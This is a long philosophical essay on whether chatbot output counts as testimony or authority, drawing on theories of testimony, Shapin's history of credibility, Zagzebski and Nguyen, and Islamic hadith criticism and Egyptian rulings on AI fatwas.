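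Machine-checked proofs are an exception. A language model can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a separate program then checks that every line follows from earlier ones by an accepted rule. Duede and Davey argue that people can gain a priori knowledge this way even if the proof is too long to read and the model that wrote it is entirely opaque, because the checker is transparent. The model's reliability and sincerity do not matter, since the check works the same way whatever produced the proof. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement means the same as the English version of the theorem, and the model's own summary of its result is again an unchecked statement. Mathematicians have been working out their own rules for such proofs, but no similar checker exists for the question about the inhaler.

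In 1993 Burge claimed that knowledge gained from testimony could be a priori, but by 2011 he had decided that it is always partly empirical, according to Graham's *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* (2018). The reason, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the hearer has to perceive the words. People also have to read a computer's printout, so by the same reasoning, calling what they learn from it "a priori" seems too strong. But Burge kept the Acceptance Principle and its basis in reason, so his theory still includes a default right to believe what one is told.

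### Giving one's word

The assurance view comes mainly from two 2005 articles, Richard Moran's "Getting Told and Being Believed" and Edward Hinchman's "Telling as Inviting to Trust". Moran contrasts telling with evidence such as a photograph of a broken fence, which supports the belief that the fence is broken whether or not anyone meant it to. A neighbour who says the fence is broken presents herself as responsible for the truth of what she says, and the reason she gives for believing it depends on her doing so. Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust. A hearer who checks the fence before believing the neighbour declines the invitation, and the neighbour may feel slighted.

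A chatbot can produce the words "I assure you", but nobody can hold it to them. Freiman finds that much of the theory of testimony requires this kind of accountability, in that others must be able to judge a testifier as a rational and responsible agent. He cites Sanford Goldberg's observation that people who get false information from a computer blame the programmer or their own use of the program, not the computer. He also cites the historian Steven Shapin, who found that experimenters in seventeenth-century England took a gentleman's word because a gentleman, unlike a merchant or labourer, was supposed to be free of financial pressure to distort the truth. They trusted him because of his social standing, although this involved a guess about gentlemen's track records.

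One reply is that people are responsible for the chatbot. Freiman thinks that questions of trust and responsibility should be about the people and institutions responsible for a technology, just as trusting a bridge really means trusting those who built and maintain it. He acknowledges the "problem of many hands", which arises when so many people contributed to a failure that it is hard to say who is to blame.

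A more basic difficulty is that the developer of a general chatbot could at most guarantee that it works, not that a particular answer is true. The maker of a thermometer gives the same kind of guarantee, which does not tell the buyer whether he has a fever. The neighbour, by contrast, gives an assurance about a particular fence. Many chatbots also carry a notice that they can make mistakes and that users should check important information. If the neighbour added that warning to her remark about the fence, she would hardly be giving her word that it was true.

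The reply works better when an organisation deploys a chatbot to answer questions about its own subject, as Air Canada did with its fares. A hospital that connected a chatbot to its dosing guide and told its doctors to use it would similarly be vouching for the doses. A user can also give an assurance to somebody else, as when a doctor signs a prescription and so answers to the patient for the dose, wherever she found it. But her signature gives her no extra reason to believe the chatbot.

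It is also doubtful that assurance is what makes a belief reasonable. In *Learning from Words* (2008), Jennifer Lackey objected that someone who overhears a reliable speaker receives no assurance, yet seems to learn as much as the intended listener. Defenders of the assurance view can answer that the eavesdropper has only evidence, and no right to complain if the speaker was wrong. The same may be true of a chatbot's user. That position is not so bad if the source is reliable, but the user then needs some idea of whether it is.

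### Testimony, quasi-testimony or a reading

Some philosophers think these theories leave machines out for no good reason. In "Can Artificial Entities Assert?" (2020), Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller asked why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer makes it over the same loudspeaker. The message has the same purpose, sounds the same and, they said, gives travellers knowledge in the same way. They introduced the term "quasi-testimony" for what such machines produce but did not develop it. Elizabeth Fricker prefers "fake testimony" but, as Freiman notes, accepts that travellers who discover the voice is automated lose none of their grounds for believing it.

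In his later paper, Freiman criticised one conception of testimony as human-centred. It requires a speaker who intends to testify, whom others can assess as responsible, and whom they can trust and not merely rely on. He agrees that machines meet none of these requirements, but notes that theorists already relax the intention requirement for some human testimony, since readers learn from Sylvia Plath's diaries, which she did not write for them. His substitute, AI-testimony, requires that the output state or imply a proposition, that an AI have generated it with no other human directly involved, and that receiving it feel much like being told something by a person. People composed a defibrillator's recorded instructions and a brother's text message that a phone reads aloud, so neither qualifies.

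The requirement about how it feels has the odd consequence that a company could bring its chatbot closer to giving testimony by adding a face and a calm voice, without making any answer more accurate. Freiman's definition of gaining knowledge from AI-testimony requires the statement to be true but not the source to be reliable, so as it stands, a lucky guess would give the hearer knowledge.

*Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) summarises Billy Wheeler's 2020 argument that a testifier, unlike an instrument such as a thermometer, can deceive or withhold information as the situation requires. Wheeler thought that some robots have this ability, and that people can form justified beliefs from their testimony only if the robots are reliable. Iizuka doubts that chatbots such as ChatGPT have it. But a chatbot that follows a shop's instructions not to mention a product's faults seems to come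 close. *How is "AI testimony" possible?* (Weng Hong 2026) also uses an argument from deception to defend AI testimony, and concludes that the category of quasi-testimony is unnecessary. A problem with this approach is that the ability that would make a chatbot a testifier is also a good reason to be careful with it.

The boundary between testimony and instruments was unclear even before chatbots. In *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, Christensen and Kornblith (1997) compared a man who learns the time from a friend with one who reads it off a clock. Both perceive something that represents the time by convention and form a belief without conscious inference. Christensen and Kornblith used the comparison to argue against Burge's view of perception, but it also means that people can absorb a chatbot's answer easily without its being testimony.

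Iizuka suggests that people treat a chatbot as a testifier when they take its output at face value, and as an instrument when they use the output as a clue to something else. For example, someone who keeps a clock ten minutes fast reads 1:55 and believes that it is 1:45. Similarly, Iizuka found that ChatGPT often translated the philosophical term "defeat" into Japanese with an everyday word for losing, and a philosopher who knows this can put the right term back. A source used this way has to be stable but need not be accurate. It would be rude to treat a person this way, but nobody minds if users probe a chatbot for its quirks and publish what they find. The method works poorly for models whose errors are irregular, such as those that solve three versions of a puzzle and fail the fourth, and each new release may have different quirks.

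Mahrad Almotahari's *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* makes the most detailed case against AI assertion. He uses "assertion" for the kind of speech that passes on knowledge when speakers give their word, and holds that it requires an ability to cooperate. Cooperative speakers have "discursive respect", a disposition to consider the other person's goal in the conversation and act accordingly. In a joint project, anyone who benefits from this respect owes it in return, because giving nothing back would be free riding. So if chatbots had discursive respect for their users, the users would owe them the same. But a person who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is answering owes it nothing, whereas someone who walks away from a colleague in mid-sentence owes the colleague an apology or an explanation. Almotahari concludes that chatbots do not have discursive respect and so cannot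 assert. It follows that travellers do not gain knowledge from an airport's computer in the way they gain it from a cooperative employee.

The argument's evidence for what chatbots lack is what people feel they owe them, but some people do feel that they should be polite to a chatbot. Almotahari attributes this to pretence, like the discomfort players feel when they have to hurt a virtual dog. He may be right, but then the feeling that closing the tab is harmless also needs separate support. He suggests that current models cannot suffer the kind of harm that disrespect does to people, though not everyone would agree. He also makes an exception for an employee whose announcement is "a robotic performance of a mindless task", which might cover many airport announcements.

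Even if the argument succeeds, it does not settle what the traveller should believe. Almotahari says it is neutral between reductionism and anti-reductionism because it concerns speakers, not hearers. He allows that very young children, who also cannot cooperate in his sense, pass on knowledge in a different way. A parent needs no theory of assertion to believe a toddler who says her ear hurts.

Several proposals from 2026 avoid a single verdict on chatbots. At UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), John Greco discussed four models, which treat generative AI as an external instrument, an artificial agent, part of an extended agent or part of a group agent. He suggested that different models may fit different technologies. In *The Epistemic Limits of Large Language Models*, DuVall (2026) concludes that people can regard a language model as a credible expert in limited circumstances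 but never as a credible ordinary testifier.

Edward Mark, also speaking at UC Irvine, proposed treating a chatbot's output as an indirect report of what some other speaker would say. A reader may believe it if that speaker is an authority on the subject and has actually made the claim, the model reports such claims reliably, and the reader has good grounds for thinking so. This fits the case of the Muslim with asthma, who can accept a report of what scholars teach about inhalers, as he would accept one from a library catalogue, without granting the chatbot any right to issue a ruling. It also explains what was wrong with the court decisions that ChatGPT invented for two lawyers, since no judge had made them.

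### When known errors cancel the default

Even if chatbots count as testifiers, on whatever grounds, users are not entitled to believe everything chatbots tell them. The default right is removed by a defeater, which is a reason to doubt what one is told, and most users have heard that chatbots make things up. If that counts against every answer, the default right never applies to those users in practice.

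Knowing that chatbots make mistakes does not by itself cancel the right to believe them. Everyone also knows that people lie and make mistakes, yet anti-reductionists still hold that we have a right to believe a stranger's directions. Under Burge's principle, that right holds unless there are stronger reasons against believing. Knowing that three answers in a hundred are wrong is a weak reason to reject one of them, whereas knowing that half are wrong is a very good one. Measured error rates vary so much between models and kinds of question that the right may hold when someone asks for the capital of Peru but not when the same person asks the same chatbot for the wording of an obscure court judgment.

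The case for default trust also depends on how noticeable the errors are. In a 2023 talk that Iizuka describes, Adam Carter was optimistic about default trust in ChatGPT because users can filter out what looks false. In Iizuka's simple model of this filtering, *a* is the proportion of the chatbot's statements that are true, and *b* is the probability that the user judges a statement correctly, accepting it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The proportion of accepted statements that are true is then *ab* ÷ (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)). The first row of the table is Iizuka's example, and the other rows apply his formula to weaker filters and a better chatbot.

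| Chatbot's statements that are true | User's judgements that are correct | Accepted statements that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 93% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% |
| 60% | 50% | 60% |
| 95% | 60% | 97% |

A user with a very good filter can do well with a poor chatbot, but people mostly ask about things they do not know, where their filters are weakest. Iizuka warns that chatbots may not signal falsehoods as people do, and that their humanlike manner may make users less vigilant. In the last row, the filter raises accuracy by less than two percentage points, while causing the user to ignore 40% of the true statements. Someone in this position depends almost entirely on the chatbot's own accuracy, so default trust is reasonable only if that accuracy is high.

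Nikolaj Pedersen raised a related worry at UC Irvine, arguing that many true beliefs based on AI fall short of knowledge. His evidence came from image classifiers, which sometimes mislabel an image after changes that people cannot see, so even a correct label could easily have been wrong. The same objection could be raised against a chatbot that answers a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. An anti-reductionist could accept the objection and still say that the user was entitled to the belief, since people can be entitled to beliefs that do not amount to knowledge.

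New evidence can also restore a right that a defeater took away. A doctor who knows that chatbots sometimes get doses wrong may believe this one again once she learns that her hospital has tested it thoroughly on doses. A local reductionist would have asked for such evidence from the start, so anti-reductionists and local reductionists give her the same advice on difficult questions. They mostly agree on easy ones too, where an anti-reductionist lets her believe the answer because errors are rare, and a local reductionist because she has seen the chatbot answer many such questions correctly.

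Reductionists and anti-reductionists still disagree about a user with no evidence either way. Suppose the farmer's nephew installed the chatbot yesterday, and the farmer has heard nothing about its mistakes. If chatbots count as testifiers, an anti-reductionist would let him believe what it says about the holes in his maize, and a reductionist would not. If chatbots came to make fewer mistakes than human advisers, and people knew it, the anti-reductionist's defeater would disappear and the default right to believe them would return. A reductionist would still want evidence about each new release, although there might be plenty of it. Better accuracy, even if widely known, would not persuade someone who refuses a chatbot's ruling on fasting because they believe software has no authority to give one.

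The farmer's case is complicated because defeaters include doubts that a hearer ought to have. If nobody in his village has used a chatbot, it is hard to say that he should have known better. If the farmers' cooperative had been warning its members about bad advice from phones all season, he should have known better even if he missed the meetings. The doctor has less of an excuse than the farmer in either situation, because her profession expects her to keep up with such warnings.

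## Theories in which the community settles whom to believe

When a farmers' cooperative warns its members about bad advice from phone chatbots, it changes what they can reasonably believe. Reductionists can count the warning as evidence about the chatbot, and anti-reductionists as a defeater. But neither theory explains why the farmers listen to the cooperative. Both start with a single hearer who already has some idea of what makes a speaker reliable and which doubts to take seriously. Most people got those ideas from the people who raised or trained them.

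Lipton contrasted Coady, who asked what justifies people in believing testimony, with the historian Steven Shapin, who asked how a group that cannot do without testimony decides which to accept. Different scientific communities may answer Shapin's question differently. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes a "social epistemology" according to which people can learn so much from testimony only because they belong to an epistemic community.

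### Gentlemen, servants and pewter bottles

Shapin's *A Social History of Truth* (1994) is about English science in the time of the chemist Robert Boyle. Members of the Royal Society depended on other people's reports as much as anyone, even though its motto, *Nullius in verba*, is often translated "on no man's word". According to the historian Keith Thomas, who reviewed the book in the London Review of Books, they favoured testimony that was plausible, consistent, prompt and confirmed by several witnesses, and that came from someone knowledgeable, confident and honest, with nothing to gain. Most of these tests were open to objection, since the truth can be surprising and liars can be consistent and confident. Only honesty and disinterest were generally accepted, so investigators had to know about a witness before they could learn from the witness's report.

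Shapin argues that people in seventeenth-century England decided whom to believe largely by rank. A gentleman was financially independent, and he treated any doubt about his word as an insult that could end in a duel. In *The House of Experiment in Seventeenth-Century England*, Shapin wrote that credibility "followed the contours of English society" so obviously that hardly anyone bothered to explain why. In 1667 the Royal Society wanted to try transfusing sheep's blood into a human being. It chose Arthur Coga, who was available because he was poor and possibly mad, but who also had a Cambridge degree, so that people might believe his account of how he felt.

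Sources without standing could still contribute. When the Delft draper Antoni van Leeuwenhoek reported seeing tiny animals in pond water, he had eight respected local people vouch for him, mostly clergymen and lawyers with no technical expertise. Boyle's paid assistants built his apparatus, ran experiments and sometimes wrote up the results. One stood in the cold to see whether heated water froze faster, because Boyle's health was too delicate. Boyle published the work under his own name, and could blame the assistants if an experiment failed. He also used objects in place of witnesses. Pewter bottles lowered into the sea came up crushed, and Boyle preferred this evidence of water pressure to the word of divers who had felt no weight. He wrote that such bodies, unlike divers, "are not capable of giving us partial [biased] informations".

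A doctor who signs a letter drafted by a chatbot vouches for its work, much as Boyle vouched for the work of his assistants. But a chatbot is a worse witness than Boyle's pewter bottle, because its training text and its owner's instructions can make it partial.

Thomas thinks Shapin overstates the importance of rank. Boyle gave good reasons for disbelieving the divers, and he was right about the pressure. Courtiers were notorious for flattery, and writers of the period associated honesty with simple people as often as with grand ones. Shapin himself notes that Boyle believed divers on other occasions. Wintroub (2019), in *The pharmakon of 'If'*, adds that people could learn a gentleman's manners from books, and that contemporaries worried about impostors. Shapin's examples are convincing evidence that standing affected whom people believed, but not that it usually outweighed a good reason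 to think someone wrong.

### Knowledge as a community's possession

Michael Welbourne, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the anti-reductionists, argued in *The Community of Knowledge* (1986) that knowledge is by nature shareable. If a neighbour knows that the bridge is down and tells the farmer, and the farmer believes her, they now know it together and can plan accordingly. The farmer has to believe the neighbour as someone speaking from knowledge, and not just treat her words as a clue, as he might treat tyre tracks turning back from the river. Whether a chatbot can pass on knowledge in this way depends on whether it has any, or can at least relay what some person knew.

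Martin Kusch went further in *Knowledge by Agreement* (2002). He held that calling someone a knower gives them a social status, like being head of a department, and that such statuses exist only because a community recognises them. Some testimony creates the fact it reports, as when a registrar declares a couple married. Kusch also held that a community's past uses of a word never completely determine how it must use the word next. On this view, past uses of the word "witness" would not settle whether a chatbot is one, so the community would have to decide. This account fits marriages and religious offices better than advice about crops, because a village can agree that a spray kills caterpillars and still lose its maize.

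Sanford Goldberg's *Relying on Others* (2010) gives agreement a smaller role. He thinks that a belief should come from a reliable process, but he counts the speaker and the people who keep errors out as part of that process, along with the hearer. A small child cannot tell good testimony from bad, but the adults around her filter much of what she hears and correct some of the rest. Adults depend on one another in a similar way whenever they think, "If that were true, I would have heard about it by now."

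A doctor whose colleagues all use the same chatbot might trust its antibiotic doses because she has heard of no mistakes. Her reasoning is sound only if somebody is checking the doses, has had time to find mistakes and would report them where she would notice. The first person in a village to use the chatbot can conclude nothing from having heard of no mistakes. This safeguard is also weaker for chatbots than for textbooks, because every reader of a textbook can find a mistake in it, while a chatbot's answer may only ever have one reader.

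### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) argues from trust in oneself to trust in one's community. Everyone has to trust their own mind, because any proof that it works would have to use it. Other people have the same faculties and the same desire for truth, so it would be inconsistent to trust only oneself. If a person concludes after careful thought that someone else is more likely to get a certain matter right, they have reason to accept that person as an authority. Zagzebski extends this reasoning to communities: my community's authority is justified for me if I judge that the beliefs I form by believing what "we" believe will stand up to my later reflection better than those I work out independently of "us". On this view, the Muslim with asthma who asks a scholar because his community trusts scholars may be using his own judgement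 well.

Zagzebski also holds that an authority's word should replace a person's own reasons for and against a belief, rather than be added to them. According to *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025), she adapted this idea, called preemption, from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Most critics of preemption favour a total evidence view, in which the authority's word is one reason, perhaps a very strong one, to weigh with the others.

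The main argument for preemption concerns track records. Suppose a hospital pharmacist answers 90% of yes-or-no questions about drugs correctly, a junior doctor answers 70% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 34% of the questions. If the doctor always follows the pharmacist, she will be right 90% of the time, but if she keeps her own answer in half of their disagreements, she will be right only 80% of the time.

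This is a good argument against siding with the pharmacist only some of the time, but a doctor who weighs all the evidence properly will also side with the pharmacist every time, because the pharmacist is right in 79% of their disagreements. Her confidence, however, should be about 95% when they agree and 79% when they disagree. Under preemption it would be 90% in both cases, and she would have no particular reason to double-check after a disagreement.

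Her own reasons matter more if she sometimes knows things the pharmacist does not, such as how the patient reacted to a drug last year. Suppose this happens in one case in ten, and in those cases she is right 99% of the time and the pharmacist 60%. If she overruled the pharmacist only in those cases, her accuracy would rise from 90% to about 94%. But she has to recognise them, and an overconfident doctor would mistake many other cases for these.

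### Whether AI can be an authority

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks whether people should treat AI in the way Zagzebski recommends for human authorities. He uses Christoph Jäger's definition, on which a person's authority is someone they correctly believe to be able and prepared to help them with some intellectual goal, thanks to that authority's substantially better position on the subject. Authority in this sense is relative, so the same chatbot could be an authority on maize pests for the farmer but not for an entomologist.

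Lange thinks some AI systems could qualify but rejects preemption for them. Users may wrongly assume that a system with an impressive record has already considered everything they know, and a doctor who replaces her reasoning with an unexplained verdict has no reasoning left to check it with. He also says AI systems lack signs of failure such as hesitation. That claim is now too strong, since some models hedge some of their wrong answers.

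He proposes that users defer to a qualified system except in four situations:

- The question lies outside the subject on which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has relevant information that the system probably did not consider.

Lange presents this as a total evidence view, but a rule of deferring except in listed situations is close to preemption with exceptions. The rule also leaves the community to decide what counts as validation, and a religious community and a hospital will have different ideas about which authorities are comparable.

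Löschke (2025), in *Credible LLMs*, also favours total evidence for AI, whatever the right view of human experts, arguing that nothing else secures meaningful human control. That is a reason to involve people, but it does not show that involving them makes the answers more accurate. Lange fills this gap by arguing that people can catch what a system overlooked. As with the junior doctor, how much this helps depends on how well they recognise when the system has overlooked something.

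Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that AI cannot be an epistemic authority because nobody can hold it accountable. Rico Hauswald, whom Mizrahi criticises, thinks philosophers should revise the concept of authority so that AI can qualify, since people already defer to things that have no beliefs. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, considers such revisions unproductive. Bell would keep the human concepts and reason about an AI system as if it were a human testifier, as scientists use a model, while keeping track of where the likeness fails. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that AI can be a source of authority without being an expert, and that a scientific instrument can also be an expert.

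Mizrahi's objection is about standing, so better accuracy would not answer it. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, base a different objection on the community's methods. They follow Dylan Popowicz, for whom a doctor's authority comes from medical practice itself. On this view, doctors deserve deference because they know how to use a good method of inquiry and can tell a patient what counts as a good reason for a treatment. Kerasidou and Kerasidou argue that medicine looks for causes, whereas machine learning finds correlations that hold in a particular set of data. They conclude that AI should remain a tool under the authority of medical practice. *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making* applies their argument to vets and warns against confusing reliable output with authority.

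Alex London offers lithium as a counterexample, since doctors prescribe it as a mood stabiliser without knowing why it works. Kerasidou and Kerasidou reply that medical researchers at least try to fill such gaps, for instance with randomised trials. But a randomised trial can show that a drug causes an improvement without explaining how, and researchers can run the same kind of trial on an AI system's advice. Doctors could therefore accept AI by medicine's own rules. A chatbot that correctly reports the hospital's dosing guide also passes on the results of ordinary medical research, however it learned to do so.

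Theorists also disagree about whether an expert needs public recognition to have authority. Alberto Giubilini and colleagues argue that the public's appraisal is necessary. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, objects that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts. If Giubilini and colleagues are right, and their argument extends to machines, even a very accurate chatbot would have no expert authority until enough people regarded it as an expert. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* notes that some people attribute authority to accreditation and others also to lived experience, and that many now grant it to generative AI for jobs such as summarising patient consultations.

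*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents the view of developers at Google, most of them at Google DeepMind. They want trust in AI agents to depend on demonstrated competence, on whether others can test and refute what the agents produce, and on intellectually virtuous behaviour. They also want developers to calibrate the agents to individual and collective norms about knowledge. This is harder when collective norms conflict. For example, one community might welcome a chatbot's direct answer about fasting, while another might object that the chatbot is taking over a scholar's role.

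### When a community's rules protect its errors

A community that decides whom its members believe can also teach them to disbelieve people who could correct it. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), C. Thi Nguyen distinguished epistemic bubbles from echo chambers. In an epistemic bubble, people do not hear from relevant sources, often by accident, as when everyone in a village gets farming advice from the same shop. In an echo chamber, people may hear outsiders but have learned in advance not to trust them.

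New information can correct an epistemic bubble, but in an echo chamber it may deepen members' distrust of outsiders. If the leaders have said that outsiders will lie about a subject, every outsider who contradicts them confirms the prediction. Members may be updating sensibly on what they have learned, like the sceptical community in the earlier probability example. Nguyen thought escape often begins with personal trust in an outsider. Derek Black, who grew up in a prominent white-nationalist family, began to reconsider after a Jewish fellow student offered invitations to Shabbat dinners.

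Echo chambers are a serious problem for Zagzebski's theory. Someone in an echo chamber can reflect carefully and find that the community's beliefs hold up, because the community supplied most of the beliefs used in the reflection. Preemption makes the problem worse, because it requires members to set aside the private doubts that might have led them to leave. Lange thinks AI could entrench bad communities further, because it can shape what people see while appearing objective. For instance, a group could give its members a chatbot instructed to discredit all outside sources.

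For Nguyen, an echo chamber does more than warn its members about outside sources. It also makes agreement with certain core beliefs a condition of membership, and its members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders. A hospital may be right to warn its doctors that chatbots invent doses, and the warning alone does not make it an echo chamber. Its doctors can test the chatbot and report that it has improved without losing their place among colleagues.

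Defenders of communal trust can reply that the critics inherited their rules too. Thomas points out that even a scientist has to assume that the chemicals match their labels, that the printed tables are accurate and that the technicians are not playing jokes. She could check any of this, but only by relying on somebody else's word. John Locke wrote that a person who accepted nothing without plain demonstration would be sure only "of perishing quickly". One reader of Thomas's review objected that the Royal Society's motto had been misunderstood. It comes from a line in Horace about not swearing allegiance to any one master, which is compatible with believing many people. Someone who tells the Muslim with asthma to trust medical journals instead of scholars is therefore asking him to replace one community's rules with another's.

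The reply shows that everyone has inherited rules, but not that those rules are equally good. Some make their failures easier to discover. Boyle's bottles could have come up undamaged, but there is no comparable test for a rule about who may decide questions about a fast.

### What to expect when a new source arrives

Shapin described what people did, while most of the philosophers argued about what people are entitled to believe or what knowledge is. Their theories predict how a community will respond to a chatbot only if we assume that communities behave roughly as the theories recommend or describe. Under that assumption, the theories suggest different responses.

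| Account | Expected response to a chatbot | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shapin | People accept its output when someone of standing vouches for it or signs it | An accurate chatbot wins acceptance with nobody vouching for it |
| Welbourne | People use it for clues but want a knowledgeable person's word before they treat a matter as settled | Its answers settle matters as a trusted member's word would |
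| Kusch | The community decides what status to give it, and similar communities may decide differently | Communities with the same evidence reach the same view without having to decide anything |
| Goldberg | People trust it more where others check its answers and spread news of its mistakes | Trust is the same whether or not anyone is checking |
| Zagzebski | People follow their own authorities' view of it | People follow it against authorities they still trust |
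| Nguyen, for echo chambers | Correct answers that contradict the group do not increase trust and may reduce it | Trust rises when members see it correct the group |

Many observations will fit several theories. If a hospital tests a chatbot, finds it accurate and tells its doctors to use it, nearly every theory predicts that the doctors will, including the reductionists' theory that people should judge a source by its track record. The theories are easier to tell apart when a community's authorities reject an accurate chatbot or recommend an inaccurate one.

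## How religious authorities test a source and what they have ruled on AI

Most of what religious communities teach reached them through other people. Muslims today cannot question the Prophet Muhammad, nor can Catholics question the apostles. The major traditions therefore worked out in some detail, long before chatbots existed, whom to believe and why. Several religious bodies have now issued rulings or statements on AI, usually with reasons, so we can ask which of their objections would no longer apply if chatbots were more accurate.

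### How Muslim scholars judge a chain of tellers

A hadith has two parts. The matn is the text of the report, and the isnad is the list of people who passed it on, in the form "A told me that B told him that C heard the Prophet say". Scholars studied this list closely to judge whether the Prophet had said what was attributed to him. Ali ibn al-Madini, a ninth-century critic, called knowledge of the narrators half of all knowledge.

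Hadith critics looked for uprightness and precision in every transmitter. Uprightness covered honesty and general moral conduct, while precision covered hearing, memory and the ability to repeat a report as first heard. Most hadith scholars did not require transmitters to understand the law, since a transmitter's job was to preserve the words. The scholars considered children over seven precise enough to receive a report, but children could not pass it on with authority until after puberty, because before then they did not fully understand moral accountability.

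A transmitter's rating could change over time. ʿAta ibn al-Saʾib became confused in old age, so critics accepted what his early students had heard from him and were wary of what his later students reported. They also checked that the chain had no gaps. When the wording left it unclear whether two transmitters had met, al-Bukhari, who compiled the collection that Sunnis rank highest, wanted evidence that they had. His student Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj required only that they had lived at the same time and could have met.

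The critics had good reason to examine every link, because a chain becomes less reliable as it gets longer. If each of five transmitters has a 95% chance of passing a report on correctly, the chance that all five do so is only about 77%. Additional chains help if they are independent. If five people who could not have colluded each had a one-in-ten chance of inventing the same story, the chance that all five invented it would be one in 100,000.

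Muslim scholars regarded a report as certain if so many people had passed it on at every stage that collusion was inconceivable. They called such a report mutawatir, or mass-transmitted. At first they argued over how many channels this required, with proposals ranging from two to seventy, but the view that there was no fixed number eventually prevailed. All other reports are ahad, including those with a single chain of transmitters. *Notes on the Term Mutawātir and Its Reception in Hadīth Criticism* (2009) traces the division to theology and legal theory, and explains that some hadith experts began applying it to their own material only in the fifteenth century, which caused much confusion. The ahad hadiths that scholars collected are the basis of religious practice, so Muslims have long acted on testimony they did not consider certain. Modern historians add that people often forged chains,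 so even a respectable list of transmitters does not prove that a report is authentic.

A chatbot does badly on these tests. Its answer about the inhaler has no chain, because nobody can list the texts and authors that contributed to it. A link to a web page identifies only the most recent source in the chain, and the reader has to trace the earlier ones. Agreement between several chatbots is not mass transmission, since they were trained on much of the same text and are more like ten students of one teacher. As with ʿAta ibn al-Saʾib, a good rating for one version does not automatically carry over to the next.

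Sheikh Ahmad Kutty, a scholar at the Islamic Institute of Toronto, applies the isnad to AI. In *Can AI Be Used for Islamic Fatwas and Fiqh?* (2025), he quotes an early authority who said that without the isnad, people would have attributed to the religion whatever they wanted. He allows Muslims to use information from AI if they can verify it, but not to treat AI as a substitute for a reliable authority.

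Muslim jurists also distinguish different kinds of statement. The thirteenth-century jurist al-Qarafi wrote that he had spent eight years looking for the essential difference between a witness's testimony and the transmission of a report. One distinction is that a witness saw or heard something directly, whereas a transmitter learned it from someone else. A jurist's legal opinion differs from both because the jurist has worked it out. A chatbot that quotes a hadith on fasting is at most transmitting it, and mainly needs to be precise. If it tells a particular person that his fast is valid, it is offering a legal opinion, for which Islamic law demands much more. Recent rulings mostly permit AI to find and report information but forbid it to decide legal questions.

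### Egypt's ruling on fatwas

The best-known ruling comes from Dar Al-Ifta, Egypt's state institution for fatwas. In *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, it answered someone who said they often used various AI applications to get fatwas. It said that AI is permissible in principle and that each use is as permissible as its goal, but it ruled that relying on AI applications to obtain a fatwa is impermissible.

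Several of Dar Al-Ifta's reasons concern the quality of AI's answers. It said experience had shown that AI is not precise enough for the field, and that its answers may be right, wrong or contrary to established rulings. It also said the answers do not come from a sound method or from knowledge of the authoritative sources. Rulings based on custom have to change when the custom does, and Dar Al-Ifta thinks AI cannot take proper account of time, place and the circumstances of the person asking.

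It also listed the conditions for being a mufti, a scholar qualified to issue fatwas. A mufti must be a legally accountable Muslim, honest, upright, of sound mind, vigilant and capable of deriving rulings. Nobody may rely on a person who lacks these qualities, even if that person is a mujtahid, a jurist with the skill to reason independently from the sources. The table sorts the reasons by what a better model could do about them.

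| Dar Al-Ifta's reason | Kind of reason | Would greater accuracy remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers may be wrong or contradict established rulings | Track record | Yes |
| Answers lack a sound method and knowledge of the authoritative sources | Partly track record, partly standing | Perhaps, if scholars could also inspect the method |
| AI cannot weigh customs and personal circumstances | Track record on a harder kind of question | Yes, if the model learned to ask about them and use the answers well |
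| A mufti must be an accountable, upright Muslim | Standing | No |

The argument leaves some doubt about which reasons matter most. Dar Al-Ifta concludes that "no current applications" match the flexibility of a trained human being, but never explicitly says that AI is disqualified because it is not an accountable Muslim. On its own, the conclusion would allow the institution to accept a future application. The list of conditions would rule that out, unless it is meant only to identify people who are likely to be right.

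Some of the conditions, such as honesty and vigilance, could serve that purpose because they reduce mistakes, and a long record of correct answers might do instead. The others are harder to explain this way. Dar Al-Ifta quotes the thirteenth-century scholar al-Nawawi, who described a mufti as a signatory to the words of God. A clerk who signs for a minister needs permission, and a forger who produces an identical letter still lacks it. Al-Nawawi also accepted that muftis make mistakes. A well-known hadith promises a judge two rewards for a correct judgement and one for an honest mistake, so authority in this tradition does not depend on always being right. A believer who follows a qualified mufti in good faith has generally done his duty even if the mufti was wrong, but following a chatbot would not give the Muslim with asthma that protection.

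Nazir ʿAyyad, Egypt's Grand Mufti and the head of Dar Al-Ifta, distinguished in *Resolving Family Issues* between the ability to generate an answer and the authority to issue a fatwa, and said that AI does not bear a mufti's responsibility. He also warned that a chatbot may overlook a difference between schools of law or combine opinions from different contexts into a conclusion that no qualified scholar would accept. Someone who is told that a marriage is invalid or a divorce effective may act on it at once. Better models could make such mistakes rare, but he would still want a scholar to decide.

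### Interpreting, copying and reciting the Quran

In January 2026 Dar Al-Ifta ruled on the use of AI to interpret the Quran. According to Aaj News' *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026), it objected that AI does not truly understand the text, that its sources are uncertain and its accuracy unverifiable, and that it follows no sound scholarly method. The concern about uncertain sources is close to the one behind the isnad. The ruling concerns people who depend on AI alone, so a headline that calls AI interpretation forbidden slightly overstates it. Ata's *Can Muslims use AI to interpret holy Quran?* likewise reports that the Grand Mufti warned against relying "solely" on AI and advised readers to consult established commentaries or trusted scholars.

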